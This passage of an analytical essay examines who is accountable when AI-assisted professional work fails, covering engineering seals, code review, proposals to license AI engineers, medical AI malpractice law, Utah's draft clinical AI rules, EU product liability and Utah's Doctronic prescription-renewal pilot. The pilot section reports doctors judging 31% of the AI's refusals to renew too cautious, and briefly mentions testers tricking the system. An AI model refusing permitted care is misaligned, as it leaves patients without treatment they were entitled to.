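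Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who worked under him. They argued that steel companies customarily designed such connections. A state appeal court upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). It held that industry custom could not change Missouri law, which made the owner of a seal responsible for the engineering it covered. Gillum remained responsible for work he gave to other people. The state commission that first heard the case had also treated his denial of that responsibility as unprofessional conduct.

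In an ordinary malpractice case, professional custom does much to set the standard of care, so evidence that most engineers left connections to the steel company might have helped the defence. It did not help here because an engineer's seal is a statutory promise to the public. City officials and hotel guests had no other assurance that a qualified person had considered whether the walkways would stay up. If the engineers could rely on the steel company while the steel company relied on their stamp, each could assume that the other had done the calculation. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* made much the same mistake with their citations.

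An engineer whose AI tool had suggested the shorter rods would probably be in the same position as Gillum, or a worse one, since the steel company at least employed people who knew about steel. Such an error is also harder to spot than an invented court case. The shop drawing accurately showed how the company meant to build the connection, and the problem appeared only when someone worked out the load. Engineers have one advantage over radiologists, because they can calculate the load independently and compare the answer with the design. But they may be tempted to skip the calculation if an AI tool saves them time on drafting.

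### Most engineers need no licence

NCEES's Model Law defines engineering broadly enough to include the design of products, machines and systems that could affect public safety. It has no general exception for industry, but most states have added one, the industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees engineer its own products without a licence. California's version covers manufacturers, mining companies, utilities, research and development companies and other industrial corporations, but does not extend to civil engineering. A common estimate is that about four in five American engineers are unlicensed. They design cars, medical devices and aircraft, including the Boeing 737 MAX. NCEES encourages every qualified engineer to get a licence, including those the law exempts, but cannot require it.

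Several arguments support treating products differently from buildings. A car maker can crash prototypes before it sells a car, but nobody can test a hotel by loading it until it breaks. Federal agencies also examine aircraft and many medical devices before companies may sell them. Someone injured by a product can sue the manufacturer, which usually has more money than any individual engineer. These arguments are reasonable for mass-produced goods that companies test thoroughly, but weaker for software that a company changes many times a day and that no regulator examines first.

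Software developers are even further from the licensing system. States generally do not require an engineer's licence to write software, and the industrial exemption would cover many developers if they did. NCEES offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013 to 2019, but dropped it after only 81 people had taken it.

Because of the exemption, the engineers doing the work and their managers may have no licence to lose. In NSPE's *Modifying Questionable Prints*, an ethics opinion that does not involve AI, a senior manager gave an engineer a set of technical prints with instructions to produce a modified version. The ethics board noted that the manager might not be culpable under its code if he or she was not an engineer.

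### What software companies use instead of a seal

At most software companies, the nearest equivalent to a seal is code review. A developer proposes a change, and at least one colleague reads the code, asks questions and approves it before it becomes part of the product. A company may require a senior engineer's approval for risky changes, such as those that affect payments, and can set up its software to block any that lack it.

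Code review can find serious mistakes, but it does not amount to responsible charge. The reviewer usually sees the code after it is finished, and under NSPE's definition, reviewing a finished drawing would not be enough for an engineer to seal it. The company decides who is qualified to review, how long they get and when they may skip it. It can also drop a sign-off rule when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a builder cannot waive the state's requirement for a seal. A careless reviewer may lose their job but has no licence at stake.

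AI is likely to give reviewers more to read. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. The median developer reported spending about three hours a week on code review, and some reported up to 16. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on review, 30% about the same and 23% less. Many brought up AI without being asked, and expected it to produce much more code for people to check. Several expected AI tools to handle routine checks so that human reviewers could concentrate on larger design decisions.

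Some of the developers also worried about AI writing and reviewing the same code. One thought the AI would miss mistakes because it had made them itself, and another expected people to end up reviewing both the code and the AI's review of it. The researchers suggested that people would stay formally accountable while it became less clear who was actually evaluating the code. The survey ended in November 2025 and collected volunteers' guesses about the future, so it is better evidence of developers' worries than of what has happened since.

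Steering an AI tool and reviewing its code are also separate tasks, and either can happen without the other. For example, a developer can steer a tool towards a solution without anyone reading the code it produces. An engineer with responsible charge would have to do both.

If faulty code injures someone, the usual defendant is the company. The injured person may be able to bring a product liability claim, or may argue that the company was negligent in testing and reviewing the code. Neither claim requires identifying one person who approved the code, which makes it easier to seek compensation when dozens of people worked on it. But this does not ensure that anyone checked the code before its release.

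### Proposals to license AI engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma thinks that people who build AI should have licences, as doctors and lawyers do. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an article for the website Lawfare, Sharma (2023) proposed that Congress or the states create a licensing body made up of AI engineers. It would decide who needs a licence, what training they must have and which technical and ethical standards they must follow. An engineer who broke the standards could lose the licence or face a malpractice suit. A 2025 law review article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, develops the argument and would apply the licensing requirement to commercial AI products.

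Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. A review Sharma cites examined 62 tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Researchers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and hospitals were already using some of these tools. Sharma argues that licensed engineers would have hesitated to sell them, and could have told their managers that releasing them would be malpractice.

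In a 2023 statement on AI, NSPE took a similar but narrower position, calling for people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would cover software that controls a power station but probably not a tool that writes advertisements. The narrower position seems easier to defend, since it would impose the burden of licensing only where a failure could injure people.

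Bryan Choi, a law professor who has considered malpractice liability for software developers, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers because, as Sharma reports, he thinks the field is too new and has too little agreement about good practice. This is a serious problem for malpractice law, because if experts disagree about how to test a model, a defendant can probably find one who approves of almost any method. Sharma replies that licensing would help the field to mature, and that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices. This reply is fairly convincing for errors as basic as those in the COVID-19 tools, but less so for the newest and most capable models, where even careful engineers may not know which tests would reveal a dangerous flaw.

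Another objection is that boards and executives, not engineers, decide what a company builds and when it releases it. Sharma answers that a hospital cannot make cuts that would force its doctors to commit malpractice, and that a licence would give AI engineers the same protection. This overstates how much protection doctors have. They have a reason to refuse because they could lose their licence if they comply, but the hospital still controls their schedules and budgets. Freidson observed that lawyers have less control over their work when they depend on a few powerful clients. AI engineers are in a similar position, since a handful of companies employ many of those who build the most advanced AI.

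Sharma also describes licensing as the familiar system in every other form of engineering, "from civil to electrical", but most electrical engineers in industry work without a licence. A law that only added AI to the list of engineering specialities would miss most of the people it was meant for, because AI companies could rely on the industrial exemption. To cover them, legislators would have to remove the exemption for AI, and so regulate chatbot developers more strictly than people who design cars.

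Even then, it is unclear who would seal an AI model. Several engineers can share responsibility for a building because each seals the drawings for one part of it, and a steel connection stays as the engineer drew it. A large AI model is harder to divide this way because hundreds of people may contribute to its data, training and testing, and its behaviour depends on all of these at once. An engineer could reasonably certify that a particular test was done properly, but it is much harder to see how anyone could claim direct control and personal supervision over everything the model learned.

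Licensing could also protect existing licence holders from competition. Larson's account of professions suggests that AI engineers would have a financial interest in making entry requirements stricter than needed for safety. Sharma expects licensing to increase competition between companies, because engineers with recognised credentials could leave large employers and start their own firms. Both could happen, with more firms competing to hire from a smaller pool of licensed engineers.

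## The case for holding whoever controls the system responsible

When bad medical advice from an AI harms a patient, American malpractice law mostly holds the doctor and the hospital liable, and seldom the company that built the AI. Doctors' groups want to change this. They argue that doctors should not be liable for software that other people designed, tested, bought and installed, and that whoever made those decisions should pay for any harm they cause.

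Hospitals are also uneasy about the current liability rules. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies. The dispute is over who will control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and who will be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states the care provider is liable, whether or not AI is used.

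### What a doctor risks by following AI advice

Few courts have ruled on medical AI, so lawyers have to reason from general malpractice rules. Three law professors, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, did this in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They considered eight cases in which an AI system recommends a treatment, which differ in whether the recommendation matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

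| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result for patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Bad | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Bad | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Bad | No |
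| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Bad | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

The doctor is probably liable in only two cases, and in both the doctor gave non-standard care that harmed the patient. Doctors who do this are at risk even if the AI recommended that care. Doctors who give standard care are safe, even if they ignored better advice from the AI.

This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. If the software sometimes finds a better treatment than the standard one, patients will often miss out on it. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, reports that the three professors advised doctors to learn when a particular algorithm applies and how much to trust it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't change the incentive.

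The incentive may change as AI becomes a normal part of care. The law will probably start protecting doctors who follow AI advice before it starts punishing those who refuse it. Many states accept treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would give, so a doctor who sticks to older methods can still meet the standard of care for years after most colleagues have stopped using them.

The table also applies to the missed tumour in the opening case, if standard care means the report a competent radiologist would have written. The radiologist's liability then depends on whether most colleagues would have seen the tumour, not on why the software missed it.

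The hospital's position is less clear. American courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise there, and periodically afterwards. A patient could argue that a hospital should examine an AI tool's record in the same way. However, courts have been cautious about similar claims over equipment. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeal court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that the treating doctor had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, but worried that such a duty could raise the cost of care while only repeating federal regulators' work. That concern has less force for AI tools that no regulator has examined.

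### Why developers seldom pay

An injured patient who sues the developer faces several obstacles. Many courts have treated medical software as a service that helps doctors decide, which keeps it outside product liability. Federal law can also block state claims about a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) strictest review, bars most claims that a device was unsafe. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market by a quicker route, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI devices have taken the quicker route, so their developers can rarely use this defence.

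A more useful defence is the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Courts developed it for drugs, where it makes sense because the doctor knows both the patient's history and the drug's risks. A developer of scan-reading software could argue that the radiologist plays the same role.

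The comparison works if the developer has told radiologists something they can use, for example that the software often misses small tumours near the top of the lung. It works less well if the developer warned only that outputs may contain errors, or sent the warning to the hospital's purchasing department and no radiologist read it. The doctrine mainly concerns warnings, so it does not directly address a claim that the software was badly designed.

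In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court, the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes this to the developer's licence agreement, which left final medical decisions to doctors. Such an agreement does not bind the patient, so it presumably mattered as evidence of who had agreed to make the medical judgment. Courts outside Alabama need not follow the decision. If they do, developers will be able to avoid liability easily by adding such a clause to their licences, even when doctors have little time to decide.

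The law may be moving the other way outside medicine. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. Some members of Congress want to write this into federal law. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a 2025 Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A separate discussion draft from March 2026 would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Under that draft, a hospital that retrains a scan-reading tool on its own patients' data might count as both deployer and developer.

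### The doctors' case

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, published a brief on liability for clinical AI that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. According to Tanner, the AMA would place responsibility on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the brief also criticises the contract terms developers use to pass their losses on to others.

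Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA adopted a policy with more specific demands. It calls for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the policy, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harm caused by a product they require doctors to use, and AI companies should have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

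Doctors cannot always check what the AI has done. In one of Bettelheim's examples, a system that ranks patients by urgency misjudges one of them without the attending doctor's knowledge. In another example, the system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot verify the inputs. A doctor who receives only a risk score may have no source to check, whereas a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in seconds.

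An economic argument also supports the AMA's position. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that there are good reasons to put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In an invented example, 500 hospitals each use the same tool to read 20,000 scans a year, and it tends to miss tumours near the top of the lung because its training data contained too few of them. If radiologists spent an extra minute on each scan to compensate, it would take them about 167,000 hours a year, whereas the developer could retrain the tool once. In practice, the developer is often the only party that can fix an error at every hospital at once, but it has little financial reason to do so if the hospitals' insurers pay for the injuries.

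The same reasoning makes the doctor responsible for other errors. If the software mistakes the scar from an old operation for a growth, a radiologist who has read the patient's notes can correct the draft in seconds, while the developer may know nothing about the operation. Applying a rule based on control therefore requires finding out how each error arose, which makes it more expensive than a rule that the signer always pays. Patients would bear some of that expense, because most of the evidence is in the developer's and the hospital's files.

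The AMA represents doctors, who would pay less under its proposal, and its position predates the current generation of AI agents. In its 2023 principles, the AMA promised to keep pressing for limits on doctors' liability for AI, and in 2025 it told the federal government that liability was a top concern for its members. In the same submission, it described clinical experts as "uniquely qualified" to judge whether an AI tool is valid for a particular use and fits the standard of care. This seems to conflict with the claim that doctors cannot be expected to catch the tool's mistakes. The two positions are compatible if the AMA means that doctors can judge a tool from good evidence about its performance but cannot always verify a single output. In that case, though, doctors who help choose a tool should share some responsibility for choosing badly.

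Protection for doctors who use AI "as intended" may also be weaker than it appears. Developers write the instructions, which often tell doctors to check every output. A radiologist who signs a draft after a quick look has arguably not used the tool as intended, and would lose the protection even when a heavy workload caused the mistake. Developers would also have a reason to demand more checking than anyone has time to do.

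### The replies from hospitals and developers

Hospitals agree with part of the AMA's case. According to Bettelheim, they generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a "black box". They have less reason to welcome liability for tools that they require their staff to use. A hospital can reasonably want one tool across a department so that it can train people properly and compare results. But it also decides which tool to buy, how to set it up and how many scans each radiologist reads, and a doctor who disagrees with those choices may have little power to change them.

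AdvaMed, the medical device trade group, has focused on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI in devices and to avoid requirements for monitoring after sale that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. That concern is reasonable for low-risk products, but it leaves open who should pay when a product injures someone, and the case for holding developers liable is stronger if regulators leave monitoring mostly to them. Developers can also argue that they never meet the patient and cannot stop a hospital from using a tool on people it was never tested on. This is a good defence if the hospital ignored clear limits, but a weak one if the developer never stated any.

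States are writing their own rules because there is no comprehensive federal law on medical AI. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

### Utah's draft law

Utah has done more than most states to work out how responsibility might follow control. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which has existed since 2024, studies how people use AI in the state and recommends changes to the law, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It can also agree to adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Slides published by the state describe liability as unsettled and list gaps in the rules, including the lack of a definition separating autonomous from assistive AI.

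On 24 November 2026 the office published draft language on "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number, and the office is still asking for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out the main provisions. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes, depending on how much a system may do without a clinician's decision:

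- An **assistive system** offers help such as a suggested diagnosis or a drafted note, but nothing happens to the patient until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
- A **directive system** carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol.
- An **integrated autonomous system** diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

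Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that already covers Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. The agreement could reduce a fine or give a company time to fix a violation, but it could not waive malpractice liability.

Meaningful review, under the draft, requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not qualify:

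1. The provider checks only a sample of the outputs.
2. The provider checks an output after it has reached the patient.
3. The provider confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. The output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it.
5. The reviewer cannot properly judge the output, because of a heavy workload, a shortage of time or missing information.

The fifth arrangement is the most important for a busy hospital, and probably the hardest to enforce. A state inspector can easily tell whether an output was held for a signature, but deciding how many minutes a chest scan needs is much harder, and Nonalgorithmic's summary gives no figure. The law would leave that decision to regulators and courts, who would presumably ask radiologists.

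Hospitals would also have to keep a written record for every AI tool they run. It would show the tool's version and class, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures and who handles legal claims. Before deploying a predictive tool, hospitals would have to obtain information about how it was built and how it performs, although a federal change will end the requirement for certified health record systems to disclose that information from 28 December 2026. The AMA would make an organisation liable for requiring doctors to use a harmful product. Utah would go further and forbid hospitals to make the use of AI a condition of employment.

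Under the draft, courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, including for how they selected, configured, deployed or monitored the system.

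If a system acts before a clinician's review, the law would treat whoever controls it as a healthcare provider, who could be sued for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, constrain or disable the system. Each controller would be liable for the full damages. If a patient won $2 million and the developer had gone bankrupt, she could collect all of it from another controller, possibly the hospital.

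### The missed tumour under the Utah draft

The scan-reading tool in the opening case looks like an assistive system, since it only drafts the report and a radiologist signs it. The presumption would therefore favour the radiologist, but it might not help much. The scan was on the screen beside the draft, so if the tumour was obvious, the patient's lawyer could call other radiologists to testify that a reasonable colleague would have caught it. If the tumour was too faint for most radiologists to notice, the radiologist would probably win under existing law anyway, because the patient already has to prove negligence.

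The presumption should help more when the error is in something the doctor cannot see, such as laboratory results that failed to load into a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even then, a jury may have to decide what the doctor could reasonably have detected. Nonalgorithmic cites mock-jury research in which verdicts changed depending on what people heard about a tool's false alarms.

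The patient's best claim may be against the hospital. Suppose it gave the radiologist more scans than anyone could have read properly. The radiologist's signature would then fail the draft's test for meaningful review. On one reading, that would make the tool an autonomous system, which the draft defines as one that diagnoses patients without such review. The hospital would have needed an agreement with the state to run it that way, and both the hospital and the developer might be liable as controllers. The hospital could reply that the tool stayed assistive because it took no action until the radiologist made an affirmative decision, however hurried. The provisions that Nonalgorithmic describes do not clearly settle which reading is right, and legislators should settle the question before passing the law. If a hurried signature is enough to keep a tool assistive, a hospital can avoid the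 stricter liability by collecting signatures that the draft would not count as review.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has put more of the responsibility on developers through product law. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. These include all software except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Software already on the market by that date stays under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

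Several provisions deal with problems that patients face in American courts. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume whichever of these the patient shows is likely. The developer stays responsible for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

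The directive also limits the defence that a doctor should have caught the mistake. When a defective product and another person's act or omission together cause the damage, the developer's liability to the patient is not reduced, though the developer may be able to recover some of the money from that person. If the opening case happened in France with newly marketed software, and the patient proved that the software was defective, the developer could not reduce her compensation by blaming the radiologist. It also could not use a licence like the one in the Alabama case to exclude its liability to her. The court would consider both the software's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it was defective. A developer that knows radiologists often skim its drafts might therefore be unwise to depend on an instruction to check each one.

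She would still have to prove a defect, and one missed tumour might not be enough if the software performed as well as the public was entitled to expect. The directive does not normally make a hospital liable for products that it only uses to treat patients. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that a developer or deployer was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital for rushing its radiologists therefore has to rely on her own country's negligence law.

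## The case for letting approved AI services work without a professional's review

Instead of giving rushed radiologists more time, a hospital could stop asking them to read every scan. Supporters of this approach want regulators to approve an AI service for a defined kind of work and monitor its results, without requiring a professional to review each one. They argue that many people can't get expert review because it is too scarce and expensive, and that measuring a service's error rate protects patients better than requiring a professional's signature. Utah has been testing the idea since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

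### Costly experts and protected incomes

Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, made this argument in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets professions control certain work and in return expects them to stay competent, put clients first and keep their services affordable. The Susskinds think the professions are breaking this bargain, because most people cannot afford good professional help. They expect technology to spread expertise far more widely, and machines will eventually do much of the work themselves, in their view.

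The Susskinds also reject what they call the "AI fallacy", the belief that a machine can match an expert only by thinking as the expert does. Software that finds patterns in millions of old cases might diagnose an illness accurately without using anything like a doctor's judgment. If patients mainly want to get well, the Susskinds see little reason to insist on a doctor when a machine gets better results. They accept moral limits, however, and suggest that people may want humans to make some decisions, such as whether to turn off life support.

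Economists have tested part of this argument by studying nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can treat many common conditions. Some American states let them prescribe independently, and others require a doctor's involvement. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Morris Kleiner and colleagues used these differences to estimate that the stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no evidence that the rules affected infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums. Doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less under the stricter rules, as Larson's account of professions would predict.

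The study is good evidence that a second professional's approval can cost money without adding much safety. It is weaker evidence for removing professionals altogether, since nurse practitioners are trained and licensed. Infant deaths are rare and insurance premiums are an indirect measure, so the researchers could have missed a modest decline in quality.

Supporters' other argument is that a professional's signature shows a patient who accepted responsibility, but not how often that person is wrong. Few patients could find out what share of small tumours their radiologist misses. A developer can run its software on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, publish the error rate and repeat the test after every update. AI systems have already outscored doctors in some tests.

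But this only works if the test cases resemble the patients who will use the service. A flaw in widely used software also affects every hospital that bought it, so approving a service without individual review depends heavily on someone continuing to measure its results after launch.

### How the Utah pilot works

Prescription renewals are a promising place to start. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure pill for years needs a new authorisation when the refills run out, and doctors often give it without speaking to the patient. Abbott thought routine steps like this left a profession open to challenge. Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, proposed that its AI handle renewals. The company charges $4 for each one, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

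The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms on which Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft". A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

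The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Only the first phase would count as meaningful review under the draft law that Utah published in November 2026. The office has since changed the test for leaving that phase, so that each group of medicines advances separately, once the system has handled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The change is sensible because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets are weak evidence of how the system handles heart drugs.

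In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After the first phase, safety depends largely on this escalation rule, but the AI can only escalate cases it recognises as difficult. A patient who does not mention new dizziness, or does not connect it with the pills, may look like a routine case.

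The list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, also recommended more checks for several drugs still on the list. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would need screening questions about bleeding before each refill, regular visits to a doctor and current laboratory results. This suggests that the original list was chosen less cautiously than its exclusions implied.

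The memorandum is mainly about whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts check shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but a full record may also show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy. The officials replied that many human prescribers lack this information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with limited review, telehealth companies treat patients they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, but letting them decline.

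It is fair to judge whether patients would be worse off by comparing the AI with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal doctor. But the officials conceded that their examples were imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. They also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

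### Which rules the state waived

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to penalise Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews prescriptions under the agreement. It also waived some telehealth rules and agreed not to discipline doctors who serve only as the named prescriber for a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient.

That last waiver is hard to reconcile with the state's public assurances. On its website, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". But under the original agreement, a doctor could sign renewals they had never seen without risking discipline. After the first phase, patients might reasonably assume that the doctor named on a prescription had made the decision, even if that doctor had never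 seen the renewal.

The agreement does not prevent an injured patient from suing, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office now bars companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company can pay, which is far from certain for a start-up facing many claims over the same error.

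### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. In their letter, they complained that they had learned of it only after it was running (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's chairman said they had found out from news coverage, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The letter's signatories also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without this may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Perrone also reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

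The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The heads of the division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They saw no need to suspend a pilot in which doctors were still approving every renewal. They described the board as advisory, invited it to examine the results, and added in a footnote that it should have agreed on its letter at a public meeting.

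The state had the better argument on immediate safety, because a doctor still had to approve each renewal. But the board also objected to where the pilot was heading and to being excluded. The state could have consulted the board during the more than two months between signing the agreement and launching the pilot. The promise to share results with the board let its members learn from the pilot but gave them no say in whether to start it.

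The two sides also defined safe practice differently. The board considered a renewal safe if a licensed clinician had reassessed the patient. State officials were willing to call the system safe if it usually agreed with doctors, caused no serious harm and compared well with existing services. Freidson thought full professional control requires a profession's own members to evaluate its work. Utah still used doctors as the standard of comparison, but the doctors making the comparisons worked for Doctronic, and the state decided what their answers meant.

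The board has since gained some influence. It set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with the state office and comments on new proposals. The office has also promised technical and clinical vetting by outside evaluators. However, the office and the agency that regulates the work, usually the licensing division, still make the final decision, and the board cannot veto it.

### What the results can show

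In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and considered the other 31% too cautious.

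For every 100 requests, this means the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and doctors initially questioned six or seven of them. Neither doctor approved about two of these. In a later phase, those two would have gone to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. The results do not show that either patient would have been harmed, since the doctors had asked for more information and may have approved the renewal once they had it.

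The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. This is right, because the AI and the doctor both judged information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a relevant symptom, both could agree on the wrong answer. The reviewers also worked for the company, although the state has started an independent review.

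The original agreement listed the agreement rate as a benchmark but set no minimum. For newer pilots in which AI starts treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, and the AI must stop every time the rules require it. Doctronic's result would fall short of 95% if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would meet it if the second doctor could overrule the first.

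About three months after launch, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. They did not yet have robust evidence of benefits to patients.

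A small pilot cannot rule out rare harms. If *n* independent cases pass without a serious injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 1.2%, or about one in 83, after 250 renewals, and about one in 400 after 1,250. Either rate would be alarming in a service that handled millions of renewals. The phases are therefore a reasonable way to catch common problems early, but the case for removing doctors' review depends on what happens later, when the state will have more data but fewer doctors will be looking at it.

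Doctronic may also change the system between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many refusals overcautious. Patients would get fewer unnecessary refusals, but the earlier results would no longer apply to the system they were using. A regulator that relies on measured performance needs to know when a change is large enough to require new measurements.

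### From refills to treatment

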